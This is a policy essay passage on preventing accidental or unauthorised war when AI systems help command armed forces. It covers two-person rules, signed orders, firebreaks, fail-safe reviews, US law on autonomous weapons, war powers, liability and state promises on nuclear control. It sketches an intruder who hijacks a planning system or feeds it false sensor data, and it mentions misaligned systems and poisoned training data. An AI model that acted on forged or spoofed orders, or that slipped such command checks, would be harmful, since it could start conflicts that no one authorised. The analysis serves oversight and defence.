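Two-person rules guard against one person acting alone. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't reach both (National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*). Together the officers cast only one "launch vote", and the missiles need a second from another control centre or an airborne command post. Other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. These rules prevent a rogue officer or crew from starting a war, but they don't help if every crew receives the same false order and believes it.

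Blair's squadron had five control centres, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why a navy might want several voters. Suppose that in a crisis each crew has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly voting to launch, and that after a real order each has a 10% chance of being unable to vote. If a launch needs two votes from n crews whose errors are unrelated, and a is the chance that one crew votes wrongly, then

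P(wrongful launch) ≈ ½ × n × (n − 1) × a²

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a real order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One crew, one vote needed | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Two crews, both votes needed | 1 in 1 million | 19% |
| Five crews, any two votes needed | about 1 in 100,000 | about 0.05% |
| Five identical AI systems, any two votes needed | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

Requiring two crews to agree makes a wrongful launch much less likely but almost doubles the chance that a real order fails. With five crews, both risks are far lower than with one. The last row assumes that identical AI systems given identical data always make the same mistake, so five are no safer than one. Real copies might receive slightly different data and sometimes disagree. But a navy that replaced its officers with copies of one model would lose most of the benefit of a two-vote rule, even if it still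 required two votes. Torges's containment therefore includes avoiding weaknesses that many systems share.

The rules also have to work in daily practice. Blair (2015) says that until 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman, but Blair cites a 1973 Air Force manual that gives eight zeroes as the normal setting. Crews also slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule. The Air Force eventually allowed naps because it wanted fewer crews, and introduced real codes to compensate.

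Locks protect less after the first strike. According to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, the American system does not then reset the codes or return the keys to their safes, so it is ready for further strikes. An automated fleet could do better, because software can make each permission to fire expire after one engagement.

### One false order

Suppose a navy has 1,000 armed boats and an AI planning system that assigns their tasks. An intruder breaks into the planning system and issues an order to sink every Chinese patrol boat near a disputed reef. If the navy has no command rules, the system assigns a boat to each target, and the boats carry out the order because it came from the usual computer. The admiral in charge learns of the order only after the first Chinese vessel has been hit.

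Now suppose the navy has all three kinds of safeguard. For integrity, the boats reject any order to open fire that lacks a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but every boat can check. The admiral keeps the key on a separate device, so the planning system can't sign its order and the boats reject it.

The intruder tries again, this time feeding false radar tracks to headquarters. The planning system reports a Chinese attack and drafts an order in response, which the admiral signs. This order is genuine, so a signature check can't catch it. But the boats also need a second officer to sign, confirming that the order is sound. That officer works at another headquarters and has a drone over the reef. The drone shows the Chinese boats at anchor, so the second officer refuses to sign.

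If the intruder has also altered the drone's video, both officers may sign. Containment then limits the damage, because their approval covers only 20 boats, in one marked area, for one hour. The other 980 boats do nothing, and the admiral has time to notice that something is wrong.

Containment is a good defence against a coup or a hijacked fleet, where the amount of force matters most, but a weaker one against unauthorised initiation, because twenty boats, or even one, can still start a war. It makes the first clash smaller and easier to explain to Beijing. To prevent the clash, the navy has to rely on the signature check to stop a forger's order and on the second officer to stop an order from a deceived admiral.

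None of these rules would have helped with the boat that mistook a steering fault for ramming, because it had standing permission to defend itself and didn't need an order. Command rules can cover such cases only if the navy treats switching on automatic fire as an order that requires two signatures, applies to a small group of boats and expires after a set time. Officers would still be approving a rule in advance, but if the permission lapsed every six hours, they would at least have to reconsider it when a crisis began.

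Torges suggests that subordinates could also refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality. An AI system could apply some tests of this kind easily, for example by refusing to attack a foreign vessel unless a separate message confirmed that the government had authorised hostilities. A test for whether an attack was wise would be much harder to write. Commanders also couldn't rely on an AI system with broad freedom to refuse, and an enemy might learn how to trigger the refusal.

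### Firebreaks between systems

A firebreak requires a new human decision before an automated action in one system can cause a more dangerous one elsewhere. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, gives two examples: an air gap between launch authority and any AI that helps detect missile launches, and a ban on AI software choosing nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.

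The United States used a human version of this in the Cold War. One command detected and assessed attacks, and another carried out strikes, which made an automatic launch less likely. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that warning officers had to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Defense Department issued guidance calling for two sources that work on different physical principles.

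The Pentagon now plans to connect its conventional and nuclear command systems more closely. A shared network can give commanders a fuller picture, and separate ones are expensive. But Kimball warns that this would entangle the two further, and that misconfigured software for conventional weapons could then cause accidental nuclear use. After a clash at the reef, for instance, a fleet's software might automatically raise the alert level of everything on the network, including nuclear bombers. A firebreak would keep the bombers at their normal level until a person with authority over nuclear forces decided to raise it.

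Some firebreaks exist only because the equipment is old. Wiese quotes an Air Force officer on "protection through antiquity", meaning that most modern computers can't connect to the old Minuteman equipment. The United States is replacing analogue parts with digital ones, which adds speed but removes this protection, so engineers will have to design equivalent protection into the new equipment.

### Reviews, experts and challenge teams

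A fail-safe review looks for ways people could use weapons by accident or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that every nuclear-armed state needs a new one. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test new technology adequately. AI weakens all three assumptions. Reviewers would also have to find out which systems contain AI, including the intelligence and cyber systems that influence nuclear decisions.

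Reviewers of the automated fleet could ask how many boats one key can control, who can edit the firing settings, and whether the two officers who sign orders rely on different sensors. They could then try to start a simulated battle using only one stolen password.

The main American precedent is a committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, which reported in 1992. It heard from experts outside government, used "red teams" that looked for weaknesses as an enemy would, and considered dissenting views. Its clearest public result was the submarine safe, which it recommended even though it had dismissed the fear of a rogue submarine crew. One advantage of the safe was that captains would have more reason to trust a real order.

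What happened to the review's other ideas is mostly unknown. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) found little public information on whether the Pentagon adopted devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned its code could also use it to stop one launched intentionally. Most of the findings are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the review improved safety. An AI-run force would need a new review after each major change to its models.

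Reviews happen between crises, but during a crisis somebody has to question the particular assessment that says an attack is coming. Few people know enough about both AI and nuclear operations to do this well, which worried participants in a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A navy could look for a second signing officer who understands both the software and the rival, or pair a specialist on China with one on the software. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an AI policy institute, recommends naming people who are accountable for such systems and buying only software that meets standards for monitoring. The software also needs to record how it made each assessment so that an expert can question it.

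A standing challenge team would routinely argue against AI assessments. It would need access to the original data, a superior who didn't commission the assessment, and the right to send its objections to the leader unedited. Israeli military intelligence created such a unit after failing to foresee the attack of October 1973. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel. This failure doesn't prove the idea is useless, because nobody can count the mistakes the unit prevented, but leaders can ignore a challenge team as easily as they can ignore anyone else.

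Such a team also needs protection from being fired for taking too long to check. Blair writes that in the two most frightening American false alarms, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert when the rules allowed three, and immediately lost their jobs. Officers who have seen this will report more quickly, even if they haven't finished checking.

### Forces that can wait

How a country deploys and readies its weapons, known as its force posture, determines how much time there is to check an order. Blair describes what would happen if Russia launched its land-based missiles and the United States planned to fire back before they landed.

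| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the President on the options |
| About 17 | The President has to decide |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The President has about six minutes to decide, too little time for a challenge team to do much. Even on this schedule, the submarines start firing after the first warheads have landed. Deciding quickly mainly allows the missiles in the silos to be launched before they are destroyed, and the President to give an order while still alive.

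A plan to wait would work only if the country's leaders and communications survived. Blair thought this was the plan's weak point, because the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of an attack. He wanted to strengthen the network first so that waiting would be a realistic option.

Presidents once dealt with this weakness by giving senior officers advance authority to launch if communications failed. Every president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept some version of this arrangement, and the Clinton administration cut it back around 1993. Advance authority removes some of the pressure to fire early, but it also gives many more people the power to start a nuclear war. A country that slows its launch plans and then delegates authority to generals, or to an AI system, may have replaced one risk of unauthorised war with another.

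The same idea is easier to apply at sea. A Chinese boat approaching at 40 knots takes about 25 seconds to cover 500 metres but eight minutes to cover ten kilometres. If the navy shadowed it with unarmed boats and kept the armed ones ten kilometres back, the navy could lose a boat to ramming, but the ramming couldn't start a gunfight by itself. The distance wouldn't help much against a missile, which can cover it in about ten seconds, and the navy would have less force at the reef if China tried to take it.

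### What commanders will accept

The Navy accepted the submarine safe only on condition that it did not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or make the missiles less reliable. Engineers met these conditions by having the crew open the safe while other preparations continue, and by fitting two locks so that it still opens if one fails. A signature check on a patrol boat would take a fraction of a second. Delay is therefore a weak objection to safeguards for integrity of command, but a much stronger one to safeguards for soundness, because a second officer needs time to look at the evidence before judging an order.

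Extra checks also add ways for a system to fail. An enemy who knows that two officers have to sign can try to kill one or cut off that officer's communications. The remedy, as with the missile crews, is to let any two of several officers sign. Using different software for each group of boats limits the damage from one bug, but it costs more and gives engineers more programs to repair.

A third objection is that a rival may be bolder if it expects hesitation. According to Blair, a Pentagon think tank argued in a report that the risk of a rushed and excessive American response was an advantage, because Russia could then be less sure of managing the escalation. But this discourages a real attack by making a false alarm more dangerous. The navy could avoid some of this problem with a narrower rule that requires a second signature to start hostilities but not to answer an attack that a separate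 source has confirmed. Without the need for confirmation, the rule would fail in the cases that matter most here, since a system that starts a war by mistake will usually report that it is responding to an attack.

Commanders' own interests may matter more than any of these arguments. Torges expects them to want integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and misaligned systems, and to resist soundness, which constrains them. The expected resistance to soundness fits the American record well. No one has a formal role in confirming a president's nuclear order. In 1973 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order, because he was worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind. This improvised check on soundness had no legal basis.

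The first prediction needs a qualification, because the services that operate a safeguard may resist it. Locks protect a president's control, but the Air Force and the Navy, which had to operate them, delayed them for years. The Air Force adopted real codes when doing so helped it save money. An admiral may welcome signatures that keep hackers out of the fleet but object to a separate key for each group of 20 boats, because those keys limit the admiral too.

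Leaders therefore have good reasons to adopt signatures, protection against hacking and some firebreaks voluntarily. They are less likely to volunteer for a second signature on their own orders, a challenge team that can delay them, or a review by people they don't control. Slower nuclear postures are an exception, because leaders have often wanted them. Reagan was appalled at having six minutes to decide, George W. Bush complained about the deadline, and Obama thought it was crazy. The option to launch on warning remained after all three had left office, partly because the military had always insisted on it.

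Outside pressure can work. In February 1990 Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed a fail-safe review in an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1990). Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, later appointed the Kirkpatrick committee and ordered the Navy to follow its recommendations, and President Clinton turned the order into a presidential directive. The end of the Cold War made this easier, because the Navy could accept being a little less ready. Even so, seven years passed between Nunn's proposal and the new safes.

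## National law, oversight and accountability

Legislators can impose checks that commanders resist, and a statute binds the next president as well as the current one. In the United States, however, most limits on letting machines use force are policies that an administration can change without Congress. Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report on what it does.

### Who may hand the decision to a machine

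Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* that letting a machine initiate force amounts to delegating the decision to start a war. If so, someone must have had the legal power to delegate that decision.

A federal statute lets the US President delegate functions to senior officials confirmed by the Senate, which excludes computers. But the Pentagon could argue that it never treated the computer as an official, because a general made the decision and the system only carried out the general's rule, much as a naval mine does.

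American commanders may always defend their own units, so they can plausibly let a machine, such as a ship's automated gun, do it for them. This reasoning is weaker for retaliation, because a commander can't give a machine authority that the commander lacks. The officer in charge of a patrol boat may return fire but has no power to order a strike on the port the attacker came from, so software acting under that officer's authority shouldn't have that power either.

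In a brief for Australia's defence department in Erskine's collection, Deeks recommends that senior leaders state clearly when domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards. Deeks also urges the US Congress to legislate for strong oversight, according to Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

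### A cyber reply that kills people

Suppose US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, protects a headquarters with software authorised to disable any computer that attacks it. An intruder copies files from the headquarters through a hijacked server at a Chinese power company. The software disables the server, a city loses electricity, and patients die in its hospitals. The Chinese government calls this an armed attack and prepares to respond.

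A general switched on the automatic replies, perhaps under a policy the President had approved, but neither of them chose to attack a power company. Congress gave some authority for such operations in 2018. If the President or defence secretary determines that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is conducting an ongoing campaign of cyberattacks, Cyber Command may take "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign networks to disrupt it. Congress therefore expected officials to decide whether there is a campaign and whether the response is proportionate. If software makes both judgements in half a second, officials have delegated those decisions to it.

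The operation would be easier to defend if the defence secretary had named the adversary, approved a list of servers and excluded power companies. The software would then be carrying out a decision that the secretary had largely made. So the legality of delegation probably depends less on whether a person approves each reply than on how much a person with authority decided beforehand.

The President's constitutional powers don't clearly fill the gap. The Supreme Court held in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress, but copying files is espionage and hardly the kind of attack the Court had in mind. Government lawyers have also argued for decades that a president may order limited force without Congress if it serves important national interests and its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of war. Someone has to judge what to expect before the operation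 begins. If the reply is automatic, the last chance to do that is when the general switches the system on, without knowing what it will hit.

### American rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that a person can do this without manual control, by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development, and three have to approve it again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the process for an urgent military need.

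The 2023 version of the directive also exempts some defensive systems from this senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels by attacking equipment rather than people. This exemption might cover the American patrol boat near the disputed reef when it fires on an uncrewed Chinese boat, which is one of the likelier ways for a machine to start a war.

The directive is an internal policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", the directive's subject.

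| Rule | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force, and senior review of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon or the President |
| Nuclear policy restated in May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the President's nuclear decisions | The President |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | A statement that AI should not compromise human action in carrying out those decisions | Congress |
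| Reporting duties in the defence acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive, weapons it approves and waivers | Congress |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | A ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and standards for autonomous weapons | Not yet law |

The two nuclear rules already in force differ in scope. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the administration's policy covers both the information that reaches the President and the execution of the order. Section 1638 covers only the execution, and it states a policy but sets no penalty. The administration's policy is broader, but a president could withdraw it at any time.

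The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require features including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier.

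The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, but would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. That requirement addresses the problem of unauthorised war better than a stop button. The person identified would still need the authority to start hostilities, and neither the House requirement nor the Senate's list of features seems to include that condition. A law that copied the directive's scope would also not cover the attack on the Chinese power company, because the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

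By mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed a final version by early December.

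Technical rules written into law can become obsolete, and only Congress can correct them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting such rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them. An expiry date would suit detailed testing standards but not the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because the reasons for that ban are unlikely to change by 2029.

### Congress and a war that lasts minutes

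The War Powers Resolution requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline. The President can add up to 30 days to withdraw troops safely. These periods made sense for troops who take weeks to deploy, but two fleets of automated boats could sink one another before anyone told congressional leaders.

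The War Powers Resolution may not apply to a fight between machines. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya no longer amounted to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced so little danger. In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about strikes, mostly by drones, on boats it accused of carrying drugs. If risk to American personnel is the test, an uncrewed fleet could fight for months without triggering the law's 60-day limit. Congress could close this gap by defining hostilities to include attacks by uncrewed and cyber systems, whether or not any American is in danger.

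Congress sometimes takes back war powers it has given the president. In September 2025 the House passed a defence policy bill that included a war powers repeal (Shane, 2025, *House passes $893 billion defense policy bill with war powers repeal*), and that December Congress repealed the authorisations for the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003. The repeal removed old permissions that a president might have stretched, but it set no limit on what an AI system may do.

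Congress has more influence over which automated systems the military buys and switches on than over what happens in a crisis. It could refuse to fund any cyber system that counter-attacks abroad unless the defence secretary has approved the list of targets. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would similarly deny funding to fully autonomous nuclear launch systems. Guerra (2024) argues in *Modernizing Arms Control* that such a law would also help reassure China, but would be insufficient without safety research and direct talks. A funding ban is harder to reverse quietly than a president's promise, but it would reassure China only if China believed that secret programmes complied with it.

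The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so a limit on equipment would have a strong legal basis, though a president might object that Congress can't tell the commander-in-chief how to repel an attack. American courts usually avoid disputes between Congress and the President over war, so Congress would have to enforce its rule mainly by withholding money.

### Germany and Britain

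Germany gives its parliament more control. Its constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed military deployments, normally in advance. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek approval straight away and bring the forces home if the Bundestag refuses.

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 defines a deployment by whether soldiers take part in armed operations or are likely to. A German officer who steers an armed boat from a control room presumably takes part. If the boat patrols and fires by itself, a government could argue that no soldier is involved, much as American lawyers have argued that a drone campaign doesn't count as hostilities. The constitutional court might well reject this argument, but the example shows how laws written for soldiers can unintentionally leave out machines.

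The British prime minister can take military action without a parliamentary vote, as Theresa May did when she joined strikes on Syria in 2018. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the government promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. The word "political" suggests that control by a junior officer would not be enough. Like its American counterpart, however, this is a policy that a later government could change.

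### What a supplier can refuse

AI companies have tried to set limits of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI instead. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and became involved in legal battles after it refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

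Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said the law already limited what they could do, and a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument against letting suppliers limit how it uses their software, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Another supplier might impose limits for much worse reasons, such as protecting its sales in China, and a commander needs to know before a battle that the software will work. But permitting "any lawful purpose" protects people only as far as the law does, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can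 waive or rewrite.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has the same weakness. The language OpenAI published bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department changes its policy, the part of the limit that depends on policy changes too.

A stricter contract might not have achieved much more. Companies see little of what happens on classified networks, and Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools in the Venezuela raid. The Pentagon also found a replacement almost immediately. A supplier can refuse to take part and can publicise a dispute that would otherwise have stayed within contract negotiations, but it can't prevent a war that a competitor's product might start. Just Security adds that the public debate about the dispute largely ignored what military AI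 should be designed to achieve, such as better protection of civilians.

### Oversight before deployment

The independent regulator that Assaad and Williams propose would take the decision away from both the Pentagon and its suppliers. To be useful, it would need engineers with security clearances, access to the real system, and the power to keep that system switched off. A navy would object that no outsider should be able to disarm its ships. The regulator could answer much of this objection by licensing types of system in peacetime and leaving commanders free to use the licensed ones.

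An advisory body would be easier to create. The United States already has one for a related purpose, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the sites where the country makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The board can't give the energy secretary orders, but the secretary normally has to accept or reject its recommendations in public. An AI board with the same powers could ask why the Cyber Command software has no list of forbidden targets. If the defence secretary ignored the question, there would at least be a record of it.

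The Pentagon's new AI Futures Steering Committee is much less independent, because the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Congress gave it until 31 January 2027 to write a policy on advanced AI, including ways to maintain appropriate human decision-making. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due.

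An existing watchdog, the Pentagon's operational testing office, may be more important. It examines whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. The Senate draft would make it responsible for checking autonomous systems against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

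Governments can also obtain information through their contracts. Deeks recommends terms that let a defence department see a system's data sets, training process and known limits. If a navy learned that its boat's software was trained only on open-ocean encounters, it could ask for tests near reefs. The best time to demand these terms is before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. Suppliers will resist disclosing trade secrets, and a company that trained a language model on much of the internet may not know exactly what is in its own data.

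The US defence act for 2026 requires a standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but the first assessments aren't due until January 2028. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. This would include a chatbot for writing emails but exclude automatic counter-attack software used by a team of 30, which could do far more damage. It would make more sense to base the threshold on what a system can do without approval than on how many people use it.

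The Pentagon's priorities may weaken the terms further. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that schedules repairs, but moving too fast is a much larger risk with a system that can attack another country.

Deeks also wants governments to be open about errors, and suggests reviews of civilian casualties as a model. That model is under threat in the United States, where Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm, according to press reports cited by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL, 2025).

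The Senate's proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses might be more useful for preventing wars, because there are too few accidental wars to learn from. But a record of the false report about the Chinese ship would help other analysts only if they could read it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recommends that governments document decisions throughout a system's life in a form that supports independent review. Without such review, a command could record an embarrassing near miss as normal operation.

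### When a state answers for its machine's mistake

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Washington therefore couldn't escape responsibility for the blackout by saying that no person had chosen the target. It would have to argue that the attack was lawful or that Washington had an excuse.

Deeks finds that international law has clear rules about when states may use force but gives very little guidance on how carefully they must apply those rules. Deeks argues that the current minimum is for states to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. If an AI system uses force by mistake, the state has probably broken the law unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or a recognised excuse applies.

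This test is awkward to apply to a machine. Software has no honest beliefs, so a court would have to look at the people who deployed it. In the power company case, they might honestly have thought that the software would hit only attackers. But they should have known that intruders commonly work through hijacked computers, so the belief was not reasonable. The patrol boat's mistake might be excusable if the navy had tested the software on real encounters and protected its data, and if an experienced sailor would also have mistaken the steering fault for ramming.

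Deeks identifies three likely sources of error: poor training, data that another state has poisoned, and unexpected interactions between two AI systems. Poor training would be the hardest to excuse, because the state controls it. Whether a state could be excused for errors caused by poisoned data would depend largely on how well it had secured its networks. Interactions are harder to judge, since a navy can't examine its rival's software. Deeks suggests that close allies test their systems against one another, which would reveal some of the ways two systems can provoke each other. A navy that knew such interactions were unpredictable and deployed its boats anyway would have a weak claim to have acted reasonably.

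Other excuses are narrower. *Force majeure* covers events beyond a state's control, such as a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border, but not if the state accepted the risk, as it seems to do when it switches on an automatic weapon. The United States might instead call the cyber reply a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that answers another state's breach of the law. But countermeasures must not involve force, and the UN's International Law Commission says that a state takes them at its own risk, so even a reasonable mistake about who was behind the intrusion would be no excuse.

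It is also uncertain whether judges would accept Deeks's test for self-defence. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice treated the need for self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that left the United States no discretion. On that reading, a state that fires at an imaginary attacker has broken the law, however careful it was. A strict rule gives governments no chance to disguise aggression as a software error, but Deeks's rule gives them a better reason to take precautions, which could later excuse them. Deeks wants states to say publicly which standard they accept, and expects a clearer standard to make unintended conflict less likely.

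Whether a mistake leads to war also depends on whether the victim accepts the explanation. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, and recommends against replacing people unless the machine is more accurate. If the warning is right, a slightly more accurate machine would not reduce the risk of war. Suppose a rival would retaliate after 10% of human mistakes but 30% of machine mistakes. The machine would have to make fewer than a third as many mistakes to make retaliation less likely.

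### Who pays, and whether it deters

Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist in Erskine's project, proposes "proxy responsibility" for cases in which nobody seems to have made the decision. Since a machine can't be responsible for anything, a person or institution would accept responsibility for the machine's decisions in advance. For the Cyber Command software, a named general might sign a document accepting responsibility before anyone enables automatic replies.

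Having a general sign for the system could work well if the general can also refuse. People usually read a document more carefully when they will have to answer for it, and Beijing would know whom to contact. Without the power to refuse, or access to the test results, the general would only be a convenient person to blame. The task of signing could also be passed down the ranks until a lieutenant was signing for a system that a cabinet had wanted. The person who signs should therefore be senior enough to authorise the worst thing the system can do.

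Lawsuits afterwards are unlikely to achieve much. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that made the *Vincennes*'s combat system, but a US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths had resulted from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without accepting legal responsibility.

Even a court that always awarded full damages would have trouble deterring a rare catastrophe. A company that cares only about money will pay for a safeguard if

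c < Δp × q × min(L, A)

where c is the yearly cost of the safeguard, Δp is how much it reduces the yearly chance of disaster, q is the chance that the company has to pay, L is the damage, and A is everything the company owns. The last term is the smaller of L and A, because nobody can collect more than the company has.

Suppose an accidental war would cause $1 trillion in damage and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. A safeguard that halves this chance would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, so it would be well worth buying for $20 million a year. But a company with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard would reduce the damages it expects to pay by only $500,000 a year, even if it were certain to lose in court. With a 10% chance of losing, the reduction would be $50,000. A government has far more money than a company,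 but the officials who decide whether to buy the safeguard don't pay the damages themselves, and most will have changed jobs before anything goes wrong.

Penalties for smaller and more frequent failures could work better. If serious near misses were 1,000 times as common as accidental wars, there would be one about every ten years. If the same safeguard also halved the number of near misses, it would be worth buying as long as each one cost the company more than $400 million, a sum it could pay. But companies and officers might hide near misses to avoid the penalty. American aviation addresses this problem by giving pilots some protection from punishment if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. An armed force could similarly protect people who report errors and punish those who conceal them, skip required tests or change the firing settings without permission.

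Regulators of nuclear power stations inspect plants and can shut them down before an accident happens, rather than relying on lawsuits afterwards. Liability is a reasonable way to compensate victims and may make suppliers somewhat more careful, but for a failure that might happen once and kill thousands, most of the prevention has to come from rules that apply beforehand.

### Oversight of secret systems

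Secrecy makes all these rules harder to enforce, but some of it is needed because an enemy could exploit a system's published weaknesses. Governments have found ways to supervise secret work. In Britain, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's communications normally needs approval from a judge outside the agency, who can refuse. Few members of the public ever see these warrants, but an independent commissioner publishes a yearly report that includes the number of serious errors.

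Congress has tried a similar compromise for autonomous weapons. Within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon must send the defence committees an unclassified notice that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length, with a classified annex if necessary. This is better than Congress learning of a waiver from the press, but the notice can arrive after the weapon is already in use. The law also doesn't require another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to add that requirement.

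Committees also depend on what the military tells them. In the dispute over the eight-zero launch code, overseers who could only ask questions would have received the Air Force's assurance. Entering a control centre and reading the manual would have given them grounds to challenge it. Similarly, a regulator of an automated fleet would need to see the firing settings on the boats themselves.

Even thorough oversight wouldn't reassure a rival if all the regulator's reports were classified, because a Chinese crew, for example, still couldn't tell which American boats had locked settings.

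## Agreements and crisis communication between states

Governments have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they have no treaty on machines that start wars. Some older agreements cover how two navies can avoid a collision, or explain one before anybody retaliates. States could adapt these agreements to uncrewed craft.

### What states have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise by nuclear powers in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Like current American policy, the promise covers the information that reaches a president as well as the order to use nuclear weapons.

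ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, describes how easily the United States adopted its version. Chris McGuire suggested it while working at the White House in 2021. Defense Department officials found it odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. McGuire thinks the sentence got into the Pentagon's nuclear policy almost because officials there had bigger problems. A government can easily promise not to do something nobody is planning, but it may also find the promise easy to drop if plans change.

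On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise covers only that decision, so China could let AI run its entire warning system and still keep the promise, as long as a person gave the final order. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. But he told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

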